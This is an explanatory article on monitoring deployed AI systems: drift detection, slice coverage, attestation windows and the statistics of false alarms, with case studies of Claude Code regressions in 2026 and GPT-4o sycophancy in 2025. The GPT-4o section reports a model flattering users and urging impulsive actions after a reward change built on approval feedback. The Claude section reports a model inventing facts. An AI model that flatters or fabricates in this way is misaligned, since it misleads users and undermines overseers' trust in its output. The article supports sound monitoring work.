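# Checking Deployed AI Models After Release: Drift Detection, Coverage of Intended Uses, and Time-Limited Attestation

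## What is checked after release, and the terms used

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system after people have begun to use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term for any kind of measurement, continuous or not. Developers test a system before release and put it into service if the results meet a standard. Those results describe the system as it was during the tests. Afterwards, the system, its users and the facts it has to get right all change. Operators, customers and regulators therefore need a way to tell whether the claim that justified the release still holds.

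An invented example introduces the terms. An online shop for kitchen appliances releases a customer-support assistant built on a large language model, a program that generates text using numerical parameters, called weights, that were fixed by training. The shop rents the model from an outside provider and adds written instructions (the prompt), a search over its own policy pages (retrieval) and access to the order database (a tool). The shop based its decision to release the assistant on three test results. The assistant answered 460 of 500 questions about returns and warranties correctly, or 92%, and the shop required 90%. It passed 97 of 100 reports of dangerous faults, such as a kettle that gives shocks, to a human agent, and the shop required 95. In 1,000 attempts to extract another customer's address, it never revealed one, which the shop also required.

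These results, their thresholds and the stated test conditions make up the *release evidence*. Customers use the *deployed system*, which is the model together with its prompts, settings, tools, retrieval sources, filters and serving software (the programs that run the model on the provider's machines). *Online evaluation* measures that system while it is in service.

The shop's *intended use* is private customers writing in English or German about orders, returns and warranties. A *slice* is a part of that use which the shop measures separately, such as German questions, hazard reports, or conversations on the newest version of the phone app. *Coverage* is the share of intended use that lies in slices with enough evidence for a verdict. Only 20 of the 500 release questions were in German, although German makes up a quarter of the traffic. Twenty answers are too few to tell whether accuracy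 is above 90%, so coverage by traffic was 75% on release day. The shop can also weight coverage by possible harm, which gives hazard reports a large weight even though they make up only one conversation in a hundred.

### From release claim to decision

Nobody can check the claim "the assistant answers questions about returns correctly" until the shop decides what counts as correct, how often answers must be correct, for which users and over what period. The metric might be the share of sampled answers that a trained agent marks as correct under that day's policy. The threshold, or the minimum acceptable share, stays at 90%, as at release. The slices, or groups of users, are defined by the two languages. The window, or the period the data cover, is a calendar month.

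Suppose the agents grade 400 answers in each language in March and find 94% correct in English and 86% in German. The average weighted by traffic is 92%, the same as at release, so a manager who looked only at the total would see nothing wrong. After seeing the results for each slice, the shop can renew, qualify or withdraw the claim. Qualifying it fits this case. The claim still holds for English, and German questions go to human staff until the shop finds the cause. If the assistant had begun to give out strangers' addresses, the shop would withdraw the claim and take the assistant offline.

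The outcome goes into an *attestation*, a recorded statement by a named party (here the head of customer service) that a specified system met specified requirements on specified evidence. A *rolling attestation window* is a period that moves forward at set intervals. The attestation's author uses new measurements from each period to decide whether to renew, qualify or withdraw the attestation. The phrase is descriptive rather than a standard term. The practice has several names, including "continuous conformity assessment" in a European technical specification.

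The length of the window is a compromise, because a short window holds few graded answers and a long one dilutes recent problems. If accuracy drops from 92% to 60% in the last week of a thirteen-week window, the average over the window falls only to about 89.5%. A month in which the agents graded just 15 German answers does not justify renewal even if all 15 were right, because an assistant with a true accuracy of 82% would do that well about one time in twenty.

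A *trigger* is an event, such as a model update or a drift alarm, that requires reassessment before the scheduled date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose three kinds of trigger for hosted models, based on changes in capability, drift in behaviour and changes in components.

### Three kinds of drift

*Input drift* is a change in what users send to the system. In January the shop receives many more questions about unwanted gifts without a receipt, which the assistant has always handled badly. The assistant's accuracy falls, even though it answers any given question the same way it did in November.

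*Behaviour drift* is a change in how the system responds to the same kind of input. For example, customers who asked whether they could return an opened blender used to get a plain yes, but after the provider updates the model, they get a referral to a human agent.

*Concept drift* is a change in which output is correct for a given input. On 1 March the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 but forgets to remove the old policy page from the search. From that day, the answer "You have 60 days" is wrong.

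Statisticians who work on prediction classify drift a little differently. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write x for the input and y for the correct output. In covariate shift, which is close to input drift, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, as when a hospital's patients grow older. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, as when new medical guidelines come into force. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, as when flu rises and falls with the seasons. They leave out behaviour drift because they deal with predictive models and their tests assume the model is fixed, which a business that rents its model cannot assume.

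For changes in the system itself, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple statistic. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x: answer, abstain, escalate to a human, authorise an action. Drift between consecutive versions is then

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

which the operator estimates on a fixed set of requests. If 30 of 500 requests now end in a different type of outcome, D is 6%. A nonzero value is no failure in itself, since an update may well change outcomes for the better; its use is to pick out the 30 requests that somebody should read. The statistic is also blind to a change of content within one type. An assistant that has moved from "60 days" to "90 days" still answers, and D stays at zero. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" more narrowly, for unintended changes that can violate what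 an application expects.

Dolin and colleagues also distinguish detecting a shift in the data from detecting harm, a distinction that applies well outside hospitals. One test takes as its null hypothesis that the data before and after release follow the same distribution. A separate test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that the user sets in advance, that is, whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance at release and M₁ is performance now. The January gift questions would trigger the first test, but only the second bears directly on whether the claim still holds.

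### Changes that leave the weights alone

An AI system includes more than its model, so it can change after release even if nobody retrains the model. Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights. System-layer changes affect such things as prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing. Surface-layer changes are those between, for instance, a company's chatbot and the programming interface (API) it sells to developers. Much of what alters behaviour is outside the model layer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that such changes can reach a regulated product with no visible change in the product's own code.

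Changing the system prompt alone can change how a deployed model behaves. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company said that an update, live for 16 hours, had restored outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

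A model's output also depends on its settings. Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models so that other firms can run them, investigated reports of anomalous results. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it traces a significant portion of them to misuse of the decoding parameters, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each next piece of text.

Retrieval has been measured most carefully. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) kept the requested model, prompt and exposed settings fixed and enlarged only the collection of web pages that the system could search, from one part to seven. The system answered 400 questions twice at each size, and a language model judged whether two answers meant the same, with the collection size hidden. Answers from the small and the large collection disagreed 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the *same*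 collection already disagreed 10.9% of the time, so the enlargement accounts for about 10.25 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains and losses largely cancelled. On 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers from the small collection agreed with each other, as did the two from the large one, but the two pairs contradicted one another. A second set of 200 trivia questions produced only five such flips, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Still, when a shop adds product manuals to its search, some answers will probably change even if average accuracy stays steady.

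The shop's order database is a tool, and changes to it can also cause errors. If the database starts returning dates with the day and month reversed, the assistant will miscalculate return deadlines even though its model and prompt have not changed.

Serving software is the least visible layer. When an engineer ran the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls succeeded, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The software was dropping a parameter that makes the chat template mark the start of the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text. Fixing this and a second formatting fault raised the number to about 1,000 without retraining.

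All this makes it hard to tell which system an attestation covers. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names and seven published quantitative safety metrics, but none published information that would let an outsider verify that the system now answering requests is the one described in the safety documents. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has stayed available since May 2024 while the model behind it has moved through several versions. One author scored the companies from public material, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The findings do not show that any company has swapped its model after testing.

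### Where the evidence comes from

The shop has four sources of evidence once the assistant is in service, and each has its own blind spots.

Repeated test prompts are a fixed set of questions that the operator sends at intervals. Because the input stays the same, a change in the answers beyond ordinary variation points to behaviour drift, but the method cannot detect input drift. It detects concept drift only if someone keeps the answer key current. *RADE* therefore recommends using a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one. Repeats are necessary because answers vary even when nothing has changed. In Ning and Li's study, about 75% of such answer pairs differed when compared by wording rather than meaning. Test prompts can also miss a fault that affects a small part of the traffic. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes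 a routing error that at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A set of 500 prompts would have triggered the error about four times on average. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Graded samples of live traffic show the questions customers actually ask, but grading them requires someone who knows the right answers. Dolin and colleagues describe such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A random sample also contains too few rare events. Among 400 conversations there would be about four hazard reports, so the shop must look for those separately. Privacy protections can also limit which conversations are read. Anthropic's internal controls restrict when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, and this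 slowed the search for the faults.

User feedback costs little to collect, but users report only the problems they notice. A customer wrongly told that the return period is 60 days has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return. The users who do respond are also not a representative sample. A participant in a NIST workshop expected pop-up surveys to be ignored or "to only be responded to by people who are unhappy". Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August 2025, but they were hard to distinguish from normal feedback. By late August, their frequency and persistence led the company to open the investigation that found the faults.

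Later outcomes, such as refused refunds, disputes and injuries, come closest to what the shop cares about. But they arrive weeks or months after the conversation, and factors other than the assistant affect them. A rise in disputes, for example, may come from a bad batch of toasters. When human agents correct the assistant's mistakes, those mistakes don't appear in the outcome data, so a good record may be partly the agents' work.

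### Sampling error, false alarms and delay

The release figures are uncertain because they come from samples. With 460 correct answers out of 500, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 94%, and the low end is below the shop's threshold. Zero leaks in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to roughly 3 in 1,000. These margins cover only random sampling error. They do not account for differences between the test questions and what customers ask, and a larger sample of the same kind of test questions would not correct for those differences.

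A monitor has to distinguish real change from chance variation. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the operator scores each interaction, learns how the scores behave during a reference period, and raises an alarm when a statistic built from them passes a fixed limit. The alarm may lead to recalibrating the system, having a human review it, or suspending a feature.

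If the assistant is right 92% of the time on a slice, 400 graded answers will include an average of 32 errors a month. If the shop raises an alarm at 42 or more errors, it will do so in about 4 or 5 of every 100 months in which nothing has changed. This is the *false-alarm rate*, the probability that a monitor signals a change when none has occurred. If accuracy falls to 88%, the same rule catches the fall in about 84 months out of 100. This is the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a change of a given size. With 100 graded answers and a comparable limit of 13 errors, power drops to about 42%, so in any one month the shop would probably miss the fall, even though it produces 50% more errors. A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence of stability when the sample is small.

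*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm. If the slice receives 30,000 questions a month, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 88% means 1,200 more wrong answers each month until somebody acts. A lower limit shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking the monitor seriously, and the calculation does not include this effect.

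Frequent checking and fine slicing both cause more false alarms. Over twelve independent months, the rule above has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and with twenty slices the shop should expect nearly one every month. An *anytime-valid test* is a statistical test whose false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how often people inspect the data.

### What NIST found in 2026

The survey by Rao and colleagues (NIST AI 800-4) is useful for judging how settled any of this is. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives the release date as 9 March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The survey reports over 250 attendees, although its counts for the three events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. This method shows what practitioners worry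 about but does not estimate how common or damaging each problem is. The literature search stopped at June 2025.

The survey divides monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended, including the shop's accuracy claim. Operational monitoring covers whether service stays steady across the infrastructure. Human-factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of people's interactions with the system. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, including attempts to extract addresses. The other two categories are compliance with laws and rules, and large-scale impacts on human flourishing.

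The survey lists drift under functionality, as a barrier that practitioners have not overcome. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and how far performance may depart from it before somebody has to act. Practitioners also lack reliable correct answers to grade against, which makes the problem harder. The survey offers no method of its own for detecting drift. Its passage on the subject cites only one paper, by Dolin and colleagues, which expressly excludes language models, whereas the survey describes its own findings as particularly relevant to generative systems.

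The survey records no consensus on cadence, meaning how often to measure. Participants wondered whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether measurements should follow the calendar, particular events or both. Another question, from the literature, is when to stop re-evaluating a model, for instance once its developer has taken it out of service. The imaginary shop's monthly window with triggers in between is reasonable, but nothing in the survey favours a month over a week or a quarter.

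All six categories lack trusted methods. Participants knew of no standards for judging a monitoring programme and no independent assessment of the commercial tools. Common tools are hard to build because metrics differ from one use to the next. Methods for deciding how to act on measurements are also lacking, and one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

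## Claude Code in 2026: three faults in different parts of the traffic

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it was getting worse. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a Claude model read and edit a developer's files and run commands. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic on 23 April, attributed the complaints to three separate changes in the harness, the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for general work). Developers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

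| Change | Start | Repair | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Caching fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had once sat idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new system prompt |

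Anthropic gives no figure for the share of sessions or users that any of the three changes affected.

### The lower default effort

Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an effort setting controls how much they reason. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, the default effort setting was high. Some users waited so long for the model to finish reasoning that the program seemed frozen, and on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

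Anthropic's internal tests did detect a loss here. Medium effort scored slightly lower than high effort and ran much faster on most tasks, and the company decided the trade was worthwhile. It explained the change in a dialog inside the program. When users complained, it added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic had misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed. An average over many tasks may also have hidden a larger loss on long, difficult ones, though Anthropic does not break the result down. It restored high effort on 7 April and later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

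### The caching fault

Claude Code sends the history of a conversation to the model at every turn. To avoid processing it all again, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and discard it after a period of inactivity. After a long break, the servers must therefore process the whole conversation again when the user sends a message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code: if a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (pieces of words), one message can use a significant part of the user's rate limit.

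The change of 26 March was meant to make returning to an idle session cheaper. After a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, then go back to sending the full history. Because of a programming error, it repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. The history still included the model's edits, but not its reasons for making them. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. A message sent while the model was using a tool counted as a new turn, so even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. The deletions also caused later requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

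The faulty code passed human and automated review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which a short automated test would miss unless someone wrote it to cover that case. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One was a company-internal experiment with message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to confirm the cause. The fix came in a new version, so sessions already running on an old version presumably kept the fault until users restarted them.

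Anthropic calls stale sessions a "corner case", but some users did most of their work in them. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, had 11 open when he commented on the incident in his post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). He estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones.

### The instruction to write less

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. While preparing for its release, engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression on the evaluations they had chosen, and Anthropic shipped the line with the model on 16 April.

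During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a procedure called ablation, and ran a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. The earlier suite had no test that revealed the damage, and OpenAI had the same problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. A Reddit user later claimed that length instructions remained in the prompt after the withdrawal. InfoQ treats this as confirmed but cites no one else who checked.

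### Why it looked like a general decline

Three developers comparing notes on a forum would disagree about when Claude Code's decline began, what it consisted of and whether it happened. The first writes short scripts on the default settings, and for her Claude Code got worse on 4 March and recovered on 7 April. The second had already set his effort to high and leaves sessions open overnight, so his problems began on 26 March and ended on 10 April. The third uses the API and noticed nothing. A colleague who tried to reproduce the second developer's problem in a fresh session would have found nothing wrong.

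Anthropic's engineers began looking into reports in early March but could not at first tell them from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The timing of complaints was also a poor guide to when the faults occurred. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* described an intensifying dispute on 14 April, when, by Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active. Some users pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and that results on the shared tests showed only limited differences.

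Outside measurements of the decline vary widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Without knowing his team's method and mix of tasks, readers can't compare that figure with the 3% drop on Anthropic's evaluation.

### How an average dilutes a failure

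An overall figure can hide a serious fault in one slice of traffic, as it did with the shop's German answers. Suppose sessions with a long break make up 5% of an agent's traffic, and the agent succeeds at 90% of tasks in every kind of session. If a fault then cuts success in the interrupted sessions to 60%, the overall rate falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points, from 90% to 88.5%.

An operator wants to detect this by comparing graded cases from a window before the fault with cases from a window after it. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of cases needed in each window is roughly

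n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. For the total, with rates of 0.90 and 0.885, n is about 6,700. For the interrupted sessions alone, with rates of 0.90 and 0.60, it is about 29. If the operator cannot pick those sessions out beforehand and has to sample the whole traffic at random, about 580 cases will contain 29 of them, still less than a tenth of the number that the total requires.

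Most of the difference comes from the squared term. Dilution makes the fall 20 times smaller, 1.5 points instead of 30, which multiplies the required sample by 400. Success rates near 90% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 60%, so the overall increase is about 230 times.

The same formula shows why a small loss across all sessions is hard to find. If Anthropic's 3% means three percentage points, and the score fell from, say, 80% to 77%, an engineer would need about 2,900 tasks for each version of the prompt to detect the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

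The figure of 29 assumes that the operator named the slice in advance. An operator who searches a hundred slices after complaints arrive has to correct for the extra false alarms. Before the fault was known, the engineers who wrote the 26 March change had already singled out sessions idle for an hour, because the hour was a condition in their code. Whenever a change treats some sessions differently from others, the engineers who write it know of at least one slice that they should watch after release.

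### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She filed a complaint on GitHub in early April, with data analysis by Ben Vanik (Agent Hypervisor, *Thinking Depth Regression*, 2026). Claude wrote the full text from the session logs, and it is on Vanik's GitHub page as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

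The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. Its most useful measures count what the model did and need no judgement of quality. The model read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

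The analysis also estimates how much the model reasoned. Claude Code phased out the display of reasoning text between 5 and 12 March, but each block of reasoning still carried a signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. On this basis, benvanik estimates that the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February. The drop came before Anthropic began hiding the text and before the first of the three faults.

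The data have serious limits. They come from one group's compiler and graphics-driver projects, and the group changed how it worked during the period. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because the user deliberately went from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more. The workload and the model's behaviour may therefore both have drifted. The baseline is also small. Working back from the percentages, it contains roughly 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 for the period in March, and it can't be extended further back because the January logs were lost. Even within the "good" period, the weekly ratio of reads to edits fell from 21.8 to 6.3.

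The complaint cites a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes the model continue. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the user wrote the script in response to these failures, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting these phrases before then.

Cherny answered on GitHub and reposted his reply on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that its absence from stored transcripts had probably misled the analysis. This does not explain the drop in late February, when the text was still visible, or the fall in reads per edit. He attributed the drop to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn and which Anthropic had made the default on 9 February with Opus 4.6. He said the company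 had evaluated this carefully and that it generally worked better than a fixed budget.

Later the same day bcherny was less sure. After reading five transcripts that a user had submitted, he wrote that the sessions had run at high effort throughout, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off while the company investigated. Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user cannot show how common this was. Still, the April report does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, so it explains neither these turns nor the decline that Laurenzo dates from mid-February.

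Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company denied this to Axios in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), a week before the report appeared, and again in the report, where it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. benvanik reads the variation in reasoning length by hour of day as a sign of rationing. However, one of the highest hourly values is based on 13 blocks, and reasoning was on average shorter outside working hours, the opposite of what users had supposed.

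### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had been through a similar episode in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving software overlapped. One was a routing error that at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

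A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users, because each user sends many requests. If every request ran an independent risk of 0.8%, a developer who sent 44 would have about a 30% chance of at least one degraded answer. In practice the risks were linked, because a server that had taken a misrouted request was likely to get the follow-ups too, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others had none. The error rate also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

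On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began inserting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a status notice that listed 56.5 hours of degraded quality for Opus 4.1. He found the notice remarkable because complaints about degraded quality often turn out to be unfounded, which also helps explain why operators are slow to act on them.

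The remaining fault was in the software that picks the next token. The TPU servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the problem until late August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4.

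After these incidents, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. Those measures may have helped in 2026, when the company could confirm immediately that the API and the serving software were sound. They would have caught the faults in Claude Code only if the test requests had gone through the public version of the program with its default settings and, for the caching fault, had included an hour's pause.

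### Gradual rollout and the other remedies

Anthropic made a longer list of promises in its April 2026 report. More staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt will go through a broad suite of evaluations for each model, with line-by-line ablations. Anthropic will add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might trade quality for something else. It will also give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the caching fault and Opus 4.6 did not.

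In a gradual rollout, the operator first gives a change to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days. If the operator assigns users at random, both groups face the same seasons, news and workloads, so a difference between them suggests that the change caused it. In 2025, Anthropic knew that complaints were rising but could not connect them to particular releases.

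How well a small trial works depends on which sessions a fault affects. The instruction to write less applied throughout the sessions that received it, so a trial group would have shown the whole loss. With the caching fault, most sessions in the trial group would still have been healthy. Using the numbers from the example above, the fall would again be 1.5 points, and the operator would need about 6,700 graded cases in each group to detect it, unless it looked at interrupted sessions separately. A small trial limits how many people an undetected fault can harm while the trial lasts. But Anthropic was already deploying to small "canary" groups in 2025 and did not detect the serving faults that way.

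Having staff use the public build is a partial remedy for similar reasons. It would expose employees to the same settings as customers, but engineers testing the public build had missed the caching fault because of the display change. Anthropic knew about the loss from the lower effort setting before release, so a trial would have helped only if the company had measured whether users accepted it. Users did much of the detecting, and Anthropic credits those who sent feedback from within the program or posted reproducible examples with allowing it to find and fix the problems. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the explanation had come roughly seven weeks after the first change.

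Later evidence on the remedies is indirect. In July 2026 Willison noted that Claude Code features went to Anthropic's employees first and reached customers only if employees kept using them. But continued use measures popularity, and a popular feature can still slightly lower the quality of code. The team had also cut the system prompt by 80%, which leaves fewer lines that could interact badly.

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) gives a more favourable account of changes to the Claude website and desktop app. Engineers merged over 3,000 changes in two weeks in August, kept the risky ones behind switches so that they could turn them off, and gave the riskiest to employees first. The team says that none caused an incident for customers or had to be rolled back. This is the company's own account of work on speed in a different product. It may also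 miss faults that nobody has yet traced complaints to, since the caching fault would have counted as harmless until someone did so.

Medium effort became a default again in September, with Opus 5.5. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Anthropic documented the setting this time, in its guide to the new model, and said that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort in its tests of coding and knowledge work. The guide advises developers to test several effort levels on their own tasks instead of carrying over the old setting. An application that never sets the level will run at medium once it switches to Opus 5.5.

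## GPT-4o in 2025: a behaviour the checks did not measure

The faults in Claude Code were hard to find because each affected only part of the traffic. In April 2025, by contrast, an OpenAI update changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, across the whole service. OpenAI had tried the update on real users beforehand, but none of its release tests measured the behaviour that went wrong.

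The behaviour was *sycophancy*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues define in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) as a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

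OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's reports, described the restored version as more balanced. But that version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

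### How the update passed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

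Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also ran an *A/B test*, which, like a gradual rollout, compares users of a new version with users of the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Staff called this version HH.

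Only the expert testers, who judge a model by talking with it, were uneasy, and some told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, so the accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argues that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. However, OpenAI had no release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against favourable results.

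### Approval as a misleading signal

Users can approve of an answer because of a fault that should count against it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, those who had talked with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that these participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality. The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, not later behaviour, and all participants lived in the United States.

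OpenAI's A/B test was also not an independent check, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the company had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them.

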